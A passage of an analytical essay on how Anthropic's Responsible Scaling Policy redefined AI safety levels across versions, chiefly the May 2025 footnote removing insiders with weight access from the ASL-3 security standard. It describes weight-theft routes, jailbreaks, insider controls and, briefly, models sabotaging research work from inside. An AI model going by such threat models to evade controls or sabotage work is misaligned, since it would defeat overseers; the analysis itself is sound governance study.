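# Redefining what an AI safety level requires while keeping its name

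## What a safety level names and what can change behind the name

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model abilities call for which protections. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It drew on an idea that the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals (now METR) were then developing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since published their own frameworks. Anthropic still describes the RSP as voluntary, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

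Frameworks of this kind usually sort danger into named levels. In the RSP these are AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered from 1 upwards. Anthropic (2023) modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which are laboratory standards for handling dangerous biological materials. A program that could only play chess was ASL-1 and needed no protection. Claude 2, then Anthropic's model, was ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that had some low-level ability to act on their own. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 and only promised to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model.

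The biological analogy fails at that near-empty row, as Anthropic acknowledged, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist today, while the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had built. Anthropic compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it" and announced from the start that updates would both define new levels and correct existing ones. Naming the levels early allowed the company to promise that it would pause the scaling of its models whenever their abilities outran its capacity to comply with the corresponding level. But the strength of that promise depends on how the level is defined when the company has to keep it.

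### The parts of a level

An AI safety level has a name, a capability threshold, a set of required safeguards, a list of attackers those safeguards should stop, and a test that someone applies to decide whether a model reaches the threshold or a safeguard meets the requirements. One example is ASL-3 as defined in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

The capability threshold is the ability that triggers the level. One of the thresholds for ASL-3 was CBRN-3, the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them.

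The required safeguards were divided into two standards. The deployment standard covered misuse by people with ordinary access to the model, and Anthropic had to judge its defences robust against persistent attempts. The security standard covered theft of the model's weights, its trained numerical parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, so theft also bypasses the deployment safeguards. Not every threshold required both standards. A model would reach the AI R&D-4 threshold once it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. That threshold required the ASL-3 security standard and a written case about the risks from models with misaligned goals, but not the ASL-3 deployment standard.

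The list of attackers a security standard covers matters as much as its list of controls, because no system stops everyone. In RSP 2.2, Anthropic promised that a model under ASL-3 would be highly protected against non-state attackers, and left theft by state-level adversaries to ASL-4. A small edit can change which attackers are covered. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to remove insiders with access to model weights from the standard's scope.

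The research organisation RAND has a scale for security alone. Its five levels, SL1 to SL5, grade the protection of model weights by the strength of the attacker it should withstand. They do not correspond to Anthropic's ASLs, which also cover misuse and come with capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for AI systems that could stand in for scarce experts in designing novel chemical or biological weapons, and for those that could automate or dramatically accelerate research. Anthropic wants even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers to be unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights, and adds that the right strength of security depends on which attackers remain outside a credible system of governance. The advantage of an outside scale is that Anthropic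 cannot change what SL4 means by revising its own policy, as it can with an ASL, though it can stop citing SL4 or rely on the word "roughly".

The test for whether a model has crossed a threshold can also change. Under RSP 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, and if it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed. The burden of proof can matter more than the wording of the threshold, because the same wording applies to more models when doubt counts as crossing. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities (help with known chemical or biological weapons) but not CB-2 (help with novel ones). It decided against CB-2 partly because of weaknesses that it had already considered disqualifying in an earlier model. This decision relies on expert judgement of a range of evidence,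 and a different expert could reach a different conclusion.

Under Anthropic's RSP 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. The same two officers who judge whether Anthropic meets the policy also propose changes to it, which the board approves in consultation with the Trust.

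When a result is close to a threshold, a word or two in the test can decide whether the threshold is met. Under RSP 3.4, one way to reach the threshold for automated AI research is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended share prospectus, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, in the system card for its newest released model, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The words "or expect" make the two statements compatible. METR, which had seen an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, calculated that the report's figures implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. (Zinner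 (2026) is a newsletter that lists a bot as co-author, so it is a weak source, though it quotes the filing directly on the main point.)

### Nine versions

Anthropic has revised each of these parts at least once while keeping the names. The table lists the effective date and main changes of every version, based on the changelog at the back of RSP 3.4 and Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates.

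| Version | In effect from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version; defines ASL-2 and ASL-3 |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Introduces capability thresholds and required safeguards; redefines "ASL" |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Changes which insiders the ASL-3 security standard covers |
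| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy; adds regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Rewords the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold; adjusts the coverage and circulation of Risk Reports |

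Five of the nine versions took effect within five months of 2026. Anthropic's update page links redlines, copies with every altered word marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.1 or the two large revisions, 2.0 and 3.0. On 12 November 2026, Zinner still linked version 3.4 as Anthropic's policy. According to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic is considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

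### A test for weakening

People can easily disagree about whether a revision weakened a level when they mean different things by "weakened". The test below was made to compare the cases in this reference and does not come from any statute or developer's policy.

Let A(v) be the set of all safeguard arrangements that would satisfy a level under version v of a policy. A revision weakens the requirement if the new set contains everything in the old set and more, so that at least one arrangement that used to fail now passes. It strengthens the requirement if the old set contains everything in the new set and more. If each set contains something the other lacks, the change is mixed.

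A developer's "Level Blue" might require two employees to approve any copying of the model weights. If the next version requires at least one approval, the requirement is weaker, because firms with two approvals still pass and firms with one now pass too. If it requires three, the requirement is stronger. If the developer instead replaces the approvals with an alarm on large outgoing data transfers, the change is mixed. A firm with two approvals and no alarm used to pass and now fails, while a firm with one approval and an alarm used to fail and now passes. The change includes a weakening, but comparing which firms pass doesn't show whether the weights are safer, which security engineers would have to judge.

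The trigger has to be compared separately. Let T(v) be the set of models that must meet the level under version v, so that a smaller set means a weaker trigger. Suppose Level Blue applies to any model that can break into a small company's network, and the developer then adds the words "without human help". A model that needs a few hints no longer has to meet the level, even though every safeguard is as strict as before. Deleting those words would make the trigger stronger. Replacing them with "within an hour" would give a mixed result, because slow models that need no help would drop out of the set and fast models that need hints would join it.

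Both comparisons hold the world fixed and vary only the text. This matters because applying the same text to changed circumstances can also change a model's level. In a footnote to RSP 1.0, Anthropic allowed that a model at ASL-3 might later drop to ASL-2 if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, though not merely because other companies had released equally dangerous models.

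The test also doesn't measure what developers do in practice. A developer that now needs one approval may go on collecting two, in which case the required minimum has dropped but the actual protection has not. A weakening isn't necessarily a mistake either, since the old rule may have added very little safety for the burden it imposed. The test does detect weakening that accumulates across revisions. If version 2 of a requirement is weaker than version 1, and version 3 is weaker than version 2, then version 3 is weaker than version 1, however modest each change looked in its own redline.

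This analysis assumes that we can say what the old text required, which is often disputed. A clarification resolves a doubt about wording and leaves A and T as a fair reader already understood them, while a change of substance alters at least one of them. The same edit can be either, depending on how someone read the old words. In RSP 3.0, Anthropic described its AI research threshold in terms of compressing two years of past AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean that the rate of progress doubled or that researchers' productivity doubled, and Anthropic settled on the rate of progress in version 3.1. Anthropic wrote on its update page that the edit did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but conceded in the policy's changelog that it "involves some substantive changes". Both descriptions are defensible. As Anthropic points out, doubling researchers' productivity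 does not necessarily double the pace of progress, so models would probably have reached the threshold sooner under the productivity reading. T shrank in April 2026 only for people who had held that reading.

The July 2026 edit to the same threshold is harder to classify. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors kept the overall pace flat or slowed it. Its reason was that such a trend might continue without accelerating. If the wording of version 3.3 covered that case, the edit weakened the trigger. But the changelog entry presents the case as a question that had come up in discussion, which suggests that the older text had left it open.

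A name can also come to refer to a different kind of thing. In RSP 1.0, Anthropic defined ASL-2 as a class of models, but wrote in a footnote to that sentence that "ASL-N" primarily meant a set of safety measures. In October 2024 it confined the term to safeguards, and in RSP 3.4 it uses the term only for the protections it maintains on existing models. To tell whether ASL-3 became weaker between two such versions, readers have to work out what the older text required of a model at that level and compare that with the newer safeguards. This is feasible for ASL-3 in RSP 1.0 because Anthropic listed the required measures in the columns next to its description of the models.

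## May 2025: insiders with access to model weights leave the ASL-3 security standard

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic edited the security standard of ASL-3, a level it had not yet applied to any model. On 22 May it announced the release of Claude Opus 4 under that level (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The next day the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected publicly that Anthropic had quietly lowered a requirement just before it had to meet it. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic calls the edit a "minor revision" to a footnote. The edit is short, but its importance depends on how many people it affects, and Anthropic did not give that number.

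### Footnote 11 in versions 2.1 and 2.2

Anthropic kept the main text of the standard the same and changed only footnote 11, which is attached to the words "internal employees". Both *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and version 2.2 list these employees among the attackers the company had to keep away from model weights. The list, which dates from October 2024, also includes criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

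In the old footnote, Anthropic promised controls that would "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The new footnote limits that promise to "basic insider risk" and excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Sophisticated insiders have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access, while basic insiders have neither kind of access.

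"Sophisticated" therefore describes access, not skill. A junior engineer with persistent access is a sophisticated insider even if they know nothing about hacking, while a security expert without access is a basic one. The definitions also overlap, because an employee who can request access but has none today fits both. Anthropic presumably meant to exclude this employee from the standard, since otherwise the words "can request" would have no effect.

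The table places four imaginary employees under each version.

| Employee | RSP 2.1 | RSP 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant with no access to systems that process weights | In scope | In scope |
| Engineer who can request access for a few hours | In scope | Out of scope |
| Engineer with persistent access | In scope | Out of scope |
| Employee recruited by a foreign state | Out of scope if highly sophisticated, otherwise unclear | Out of scope, whatever their access |

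Version 2.1 was unclear about the recruited employee. In the main text, Anthropic already excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, including through "insider compromise", but in the footnote it excluded only highly sophisticated recruits. Dropping the words "highly sophisticated" therefore probably changed little. The important change concerns the two engineers, who might steal the weights for money, out of conviction or on behalf of a criminal group.

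### Why the share of staff with access matters

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 1,000 employees and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. The footnote excludes from the standard any employee who has access or can request it. If there are 50 such employees (5% of the staff), the chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − 0.9999^50, or about 0.5% a year. If there are 600 (60%), the chance is about 5.8%.

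Even the 5% of staff with access may account for most of the insider risk, because they have fewer defences to overcome. Suppose that, before the developer adds any ASL-3 controls, an attempt succeeds half the time for someone with access and one time in fifty for someone without it. In the company where 50 of the 1,000 staff have access, those 50 contribute a relative risk of 50 × 0.5 = 25 and the other 950 contribute 950 × 0.02 = 19, so 5% of the staff would account for 57% of the insider risk. In the company where 600 have access, they would account for 97%.

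These numbers help apply the weakening test. The capability thresholds have the same wording in both versions, so the same models need ASL-3, but the set of acceptable safeguards changed. A developer might stop accountants and outside hackers but let any engineer with access, acting alone, copy the weights. By the numbers above, that developer has not mitigated most insider risk, so it fails version 2.1 but can pass version 2.2.

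The edit is best classed as a weakening. It would be a mixed change if a firm could have met the old footnote by guarding against its engineers and neglecting its accountants, but in both versions Anthropic also required strong perimeters and access controls around the weights, which would rule out that neglect.

The older ASL-2 standard, on which Anthropic built its ASL-3 measures, still covered the engineers. It includes strict protocols for copying weights and an insider risk programme that ties access to job roles. But Anthropic describes ASL-2 security only as likely to thwart most opportunistic attackers, a much weaker assurance than ASL-3's "highly protected".

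### Anthropic's reasons

In the changelog of version 2.2, Anthropic defended the edit separately for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. The first, CBRN-3, concerns help with weapons for people with basic technical training. Here Anthropic worried about large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting strategy that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that the relatively small number of employees who might be able to steal the model did not significantly affect the risk.

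Attackers are plausibly more likely to use a jailbreak than to steal the weights, because anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak, while a thief has to get past a security team and risks prison. But theft is harder to undo. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it aimed to reinforce its filters against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks. It cannot patch a stolen copy of the model. Anthropic also explained in the report that stolen weights would give attackers persistent and unfettered access, allowing the long, harmful exchanges central to its threat model.

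The number of potential thieves is also a poor guide to the number of eventual users, since a single thief could post the weights online. Greenblatt made the related point that as models become more valuable, people will have reasons to steal them unrelated to weapons, and the copies might then spread widely. He nevertheless had some sympathy for Anthropic's position on CBRN-3 and accepted that security might not matter very much for models at that threshold.

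A model reaches the AI R&D-4 threshold when it can do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic argued that the threats at this threshold generally do not depend on theft, and it was more concerned about AI systems sabotaging work from inside. But if theft hardly mattered at this threshold, it is hard to see why Anthropic required a standard against theft there at all. Strong security could also help contain a misbehaving model, but Anthropic did not make that argument in the changelog.

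Greenblatt thought the theft of a model that can replace junior researchers mattered a great deal. Such a model is fast and cheap, and might be superhuman at some narrow tasks, so it could seriously speed up AI research. If a hostile or less careful developer obtained a copy, the danger could grow even if the model never sabotaged anything at Anthropic.

### The protections in place on 22 May

Anthropic kept building defences against the insiders it had just excluded from the ASL-3 security standard. It described a system of two-party control, under which any employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. An engineer would therefore have to persuade or deceive a colleague to copy the weights.

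Limits on outgoing data would also slow such an engineer down. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so capping the rate at which data leaves the secure environment could give Anthropic time to notice and block the transfer. The company called these limits preliminary but expected them eventually to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

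Both measures fit plans that Anthropic had published in October 2024 and described as non-binding. Anthropic intended to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights through multi-party authorisation, give researchers tools that worked without direct access, and set up a structured insider threat programme. Actual protection against engineers may well have improved during the same months that Anthropic lowered the required minimum.

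Anthropic may have removed the requirement, which it was working to meet, because its partial controls were not enough. To pass, it had to show that it was highly protected against the groups in scope, and its report suggests that some gaps remained. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, and insiders are better placed than outsiders to know about bypasses. This motive is a guess, and Anthropic itself argued that the protection was unnecessary, not that it was out of reach.

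Anthropic had estimated in its policy that ASL-3 security would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work in security or adjacent roles. It reported a share of 5.2%, near the bottom of that range, and said that this fulfilled its commitment. The figure does not show how many of those people worked on insider threats.

In its activation report, Anthropic listed basic insiders as in scope and sophisticated and state-compromised insiders as out of scope. It referred readers to RSP 2.2 for the distinction and reprinted the whole standard, including the new footnote, in an appendix, but did not mention that it had introduced the distinction eight days earlier. The abstract described the measures simply as protecting weights "against non-state threat actors", although an engineer who steals weights for money is also a non-state actor.

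### How many people the footnote excludes

Greenblatt pointed out that Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes model weights. He guessed that the phrase might cover any work with the weights except through a tightly restricted interface. If so, the footnote could exclude a high fraction of the technical staff.

Anthropic's published statements do not establish how many employees fall outside the standard. The changelog mentions a "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft, but these are not necessarily the same employees who have access to the weights or can request it. Anthropic also did not say how many employees may submit a request under two-party control. Under the definition, an engineer who loses persistent access but can still request it each time remains outside the standard, even though the change makes the weights safer.

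Anthropic staff discussed the footnote publicly in November 2025, after a dispute about people outside the company. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, had noticed that Anthropic sends Claude's weights to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's data centres. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a corporate espionage team at one of these firms could extract the weights if a senior executive supported it, because the team would have virtually unlimited physical access to the machines. Since ASL-3 requires protection against corporate espionage teams, he concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

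Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May update addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that the update put Habryka's scenario out of scope. Citing a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, he argued that an insider could be someone at a partner company with authorised access.

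Habryka thought the word plainly meant Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors, and said the people he had consulted agreed. They had expected the policy to exclude some 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky understood Habryka to be putting the number at 2,000 to 3,000. He disputed this and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He acknowledged that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the definition referred to systems that process them.

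This argument would have mattered much less under version 2.1, which would have covered a Google engineer who stole Claude's weights on a manager's orders whether they counted as an insider or as part of a corporate espionage team. Under version 2.2, the standard doesn't cover the engineer if they count as an insider.

Habryka's reading fits the text better. Anthropic justified the exclusion in the changelog by the small number of *employees* who could steal a model, and elsewhere in the standard it promised to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the same criteria. Karnofsky's reading makes some practical sense, because people with authorised access are hard to defend against, no matter who employs them. He was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and thought that security against most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat. He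 said he would push for clearer text in the next version. Habryka didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless and had long thought its security commitments unrealistically aggressive.

The two estimates of the excluded group's size differ by a factor of at least 20. Even if the higher estimate is far too high, Greenblatt was right that outsiders could not tell from the policy how much protection Anthropic had removed.

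### Outsiders who use an insider's access

Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could exclude insiders from the standard and still be highly protected against organised cybercriminals, who remained in scope. Hackers often begin by compromising an employee's account or laptop and then use that employee's access. The first attack route in Anthropic's own activation report is the compromise of employee devices, for example through malware or stolen passwords. Anthropic presented two-party control as a way to stop one compromised account from exposing the weights.

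The new footnote excludes an engineer who steals the weights, but Anthropic must still stop a criminal from outside who takes over an honest engineer's account. In both cases, the computer system may receive the same request from the same account, so a control that stops the criminal would often stop the engineer too. If Anthropic had enough such controls, it gained little by excluding the engineer, and if it didn't, its promise about cybercriminals is doubtful.

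Some defences work only against outsiders, so that dilemma is too simple. Anthropic allows only approved software to run on its devices, for instance, which blocks much malware but does not stop an engineer who uses the approved tools. An engineer can also wait for months and may know which colleague approves requests without reading them. A company could therefore be well protected against hackers and still be vulnerable to its own staff. If any one engineer could take the weights alone, though, the company probably would not be well protected against hackers either. The boundary between insiders and outsiders is also unclear in places. Anthropic listed coercing employees to help in an attack as a kind of physical attack, and did not explain whether a coerced engineer counts as a sophisticated insider.

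Greenblatt mentioned another drawback. Employees who understand security can easily judge Anthropic's by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. Once Anthropic no longer aims to stop such employees, an engineer who finds an easy way to steal the weights has less reason to conclude that the company is breaking its policy, or to complain.

### The range of models under ASL-3

Anthropic's reasons in the changelog concern models at the two thresholds where ASL-3 security begins to apply. But the standard also covers more capable models, up to the next thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5. Greenblatt argued that it has to be adequate for the most capable models it covers.

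Those upper thresholds are very high. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic defined this as helping a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. AI R&D-5 requires AI progress to accelerate dramatically. Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models had grown about 35-fold a year, the product of yearly gains from more computing power (4.2-fold), better algorithms (2.8-fold) and improvements after training (3-fold). Two years of such growth in one year would be a 35²-fold increase, or roughly 1,000-fold.

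A model just below the threshold for ASL-4 security could still be very valuable to a rival developer. Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic might not require ASL-4 security until AI was speeding up AI research about fivefold, and that models at the bottom of the ASL-3 range would already speed it up about one and a half times. He suggested that AI R&D-4 should trigger ASL-4 security instead. Anthropic's claim that sabotage matters more than theft is much harder to defend near the top of the ASL-3 range. Anthropic itself required protection against theft by states at AI R&D-5, and expected that even this might not be enough.

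Anthropic had some protection against this problem. It could keep a model under ASL-3 only if it showed that the model was far enough from the next thresholds, which excludes the top of the range. It also had to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, and could bring insiders back into the standard before it trained a much stronger model. But these provisions depend on Anthropic measuring capabilities accurately and acting in time, and Greenblatt thought measurements might lag behind the models. This seems the most serious of his objections to Anthropic's reasoning, because the changelog contains no answer to it.

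### Whether Anthropic complied before 14 May

Greenblatt asked why Anthropic changed the requirement when it did. He suspected that Anthropic's security met the new footnote but not the old one, in which case the company might have been in breach before the edit.

Under both version 2.1 and version 2.2, if Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. If Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards were not ready at that point, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that provided the same level of assurance. Anthropic's example was storing the weights in an isolated network used for nothing else. If interim measures failed too, Anthropic had to delete the weights. It also had to pause training comparably capable models until the security standard was in place.

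Whether these duties applied before 14 May depends on when Anthropic decided that it could not rule out CBRN-3 for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported that after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet it had decided to prepare stronger protections for its next most advanced model, whether or not that model needed them. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it "proactively decided" on ASL-3 in the lead-up to the release. It gave no date in either place. Preparing early is voluntary, but once Anthropic found that it could not rule out the threshold, its own policy required ASL-3, even though the company called the step precautionary.

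Greenblatt listed several innocent explanations. Anthropic might have had temporary measures that satisfied the old footnote but were too burdensome to keep, and it might have deleted every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the new version took effect. A late security review might have found a weakness, which the company then covered with temporary measures. Or Anthropic might have made the capability decision after 14 May, so that the old footnote never applied to the model. Greenblatt hoped this last explanation was wrong, because it would leave at most eight days between the decision and the release. He thought it would be worse still if Anthropic had delayed its tests until the security requirement was weaker.

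The timing may also have a more ordinary explanation than a breach. Before it could apply ASL-3, Anthropic had to write a Safeguards Report arguing that it met each requirement. Someone who has to defend the words "most insider risk" in that report may well conclude that the company promised more than it needs. This explanation would still mean that Anthropic revised the requirement because it was about to be held to it.

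The public evidence doesn't show which of these accounts is right. The dated capability decision and the Safeguards Report would help, as would any plan for interim measures, which Anthropic had to share with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has admitted breaches before, disclosing in October 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic prompting techniques out of some tests. The same page lists no shortfall for May 2025, which counts slightly in the company's favour. But "most insider risk" is vague, and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the authority to interpret the policy, so a modest set of controls might have passed.

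Greenblatt didn't think temporarily weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was a great danger in itself. He also appreciated that Anthropic published and explained its changes, and he considered most other developers' policies worse. But he complained that outsiders had to trust the company about its compliance, and the later exchange with Habryka gave them little more information about it.

### The clause on competitors

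A separate footnote, identical in versions 2.1 and 2.2, also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and thereby posed a serious risk to the world. The additional risk from Anthropic would be small in that situation. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

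Anthropic did not cite this clause or mention competitors in its reasons in the changelog for the May edit. It used the ordinary procedure for amending the policy instead. Because Anthropic claimed that protection against these insiders was unnecessary at ASL-3, it did not have to admit that it was accepting more risk or make a case to the government.

A defender of the edit could still argue that protecting Claude's weights from a few engineers achieves little, because less secure companies will soon build or openly release equally capable models. Greenblatt anticipated this argument and replied that the RSP was meant to describe precautions that would keep risks acceptable if every developer adopted similar ones. A standard that is adequate only because other companies are careless would not meet that aim, and Anthropic had promised in the competitor clause to say openly if it was relying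 on such a standard.

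## October 2024: ASL-2 and ASL-3 are rewritten

Version 2.0 of the RSP, in effect from 15 October 2024, introduced the insider footnote that Anthropic narrowed in May 2025. It also changed the meaning of "ASL", the triggers and safeguards of ASL-3, the rules for testing models and one promise in ASL-2. The new ASL-3 text had no immediate effect because no Anthropic model needed ASL-3 yet, but the changes to ASL-2 and the testing rules applied at once.

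The table applies the weakening test to the main changes. For the testing rules, it compares the testing practices that would satisfy each version.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "ASL" | Models and safeguards; one full set of safeguards per level | Safeguards only; each threshold has its own set | Weaker for AI research |
| Targeted theft by states | Possible only at "significant expense" | Out of scope | Weaker |
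| Untargeted theft by states | Possible only at "significant expense" | In scope, "highly protected" | Stronger |
| ASL-3 security measures, including those against insiders | Named controls | Outcomes, threat models and audits | Mixed |
| ASL-3 red-teaming | Experts fail to get seriously useful help | Attackers are highly unlikely to get it consistently | Weaker |
| Misuse trigger | Any catastrophic misuse | CBRN weapons, for people with basic training | Mixed |
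| Autonomy trigger | Half of a set of 2–8 hour tasks | Work of a junior AI researcher, or dramatic acceleration | Weaker |
| Distillation attacks at ASL-2 | Monitoring | No promise | Weaker |
| Basis for a decision on capabilities | Tests set in advance | Affirmative case that the model is safely below the threshold | Mixed |
| Effort to draw out abilities | Up to 1% of training cost | Whatever realistic attackers could manage | Mixed |
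| Safety buffer | 6x effective compute | Informal forecasts | Unclear |
| Longest interval between tests | Three months | Six months | Weaker |
| Reports and review | Few formal requirements | Written reports, internal critique, outside input | Stronger |

### ASL as a name for safeguards

Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, a model that reached ASL-3 for any reason needed the full set of safeguards against both theft and misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, limited the term "ASL" to safeguards and gave each capability threshold its own list of required ones. Anthropic wanted to match safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad categories of models.

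The new definition did not lower any requirement by itself, since Anthropic could have applied both the security and deployment halves of ASL-3 to every threshold. But for a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic required only the security half "at minimum". It expected to add protection against theft by states and a written case about misaligned goals, but put off the details until models came closer to the threshold. Until then, a developer could comply by using ASL-3 security and ordinary ASL-2 misuse filters for such a model, whereas version 1.0 would also have required ASL-3 deployment measures.

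### Security against states and insiders

Anthropic originally promised that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal an ASL-3 model's weights, and that states could not steal them "without significant expense". In version 2.0 it put state programmes that specifically target the company out of scope.

Anthropic never put a figure on "significant expense", so it is hard to say how much protection the old promise offered. Defences that stop organised criminals also make attacks more expensive for an intelligence service, so a company that kept criminals out would often have kept the promise about states too. But some attacks are cheap for a state and unavailable to most criminals, such as threatening an employee's relatives abroad. A company that did not defend against these could meet the new standard without meeting the old one.

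Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. This argument is reasonable for weapons, because a state with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model that helps undergraduates. It is weaker for a model that can do AI research, because a state could use the model to speed up its own AI programme.

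The revision required Anthropic to be highly protected against state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, whereas previously it only had to make theft expensive for them. The changelog says the revision "clarified which actors are in and out of scope", although it raised the required protection against some actors and lowered it against others.

For insiders, by contrast, Anthropic replaced named controls with a promised result. In the appendix to version 1.0, it had committed to insider threat programmes with multi-party controls, indirect access to weights through managed interfaces, and a security team that would test for insider threats. In version 2.0, it promised instead to mitigate most insider risk. In 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 promise to exclude engineers with access to the weights, whom the version 1.0 controls would have constrained.

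### Why a list and an outcome are hard to rank

In the old appendix, Anthropic also committed to cryptographic signatures on its software, physical sweeps for intruders, limits on queries per account and honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them, among other measures. Version 2.0 dropped most of these from its binding text. It instead required Anthropic to model the threats, align with industry security frameworks, plan audits and document how partners' environments would meet the same criteria.

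In version 1.0, Anthropic promised both to take every security measure on a list and to keep the relevant attackers out. Dropping the list would, by itself, have weakened the standard, because more security arrangements would have met it. But when Anthropic dropped the list in version 2.0, it also added procedural requirements and changed which attackers had to be kept out. As a result, a company with every listed measure but no audit plan used to pass and now fails, while one with good audits but no honeypots used to fail and now passes.

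The formula leaves out a practical difference between listing measures and promising a result. Whether a company has honeypots is a yes-or-no question that outsiders can in principle check, but whether criminals are unlikely to succeed is a judgement that version 2.0 leaves to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The size of O′ therefore depends on those two officers' standards and can't be determined from the text. A list, however, goes out of date. A company could have every measure on a 2023 list and be defenceless against a technique that attackers invented in 2025, whereas a promise to keep attackers out would still require it to respond.

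The old list was also less exact than this comparison implies. Anthropic called the items on it "themes" and promised to publish a fuller list once RAND had released a report on securing model weights. According to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, which compares the two versions, RAND published the report in late May 2024 and the fuller list never appeared.

Many of the measures, including physical sweeps and honeypots with fake model weights, reappeared among the non-binding plans that Anthropic published on the day version 2.0 took effect. Anthropic evidently still meant to implement them, but abandoning them would no longer by itself break the policy.

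The deployment standard changed in a similar way, and the effect is clearer for red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. In version 1.0, world-class experts had to spend at least many dozens of hours on each topic without extracting information that significantly enables catastrophic misuse. In version 2.0, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to *consistently* extract information that *greatly* increases their ability to cause catastrophe, compared with other available tools. If an expert gets one dangerous answer but cannot do so again, the system fails the old requirement but may pass the new one. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days, and asked only for "any necessary retention of logs".

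### Fewer models need ASL-3

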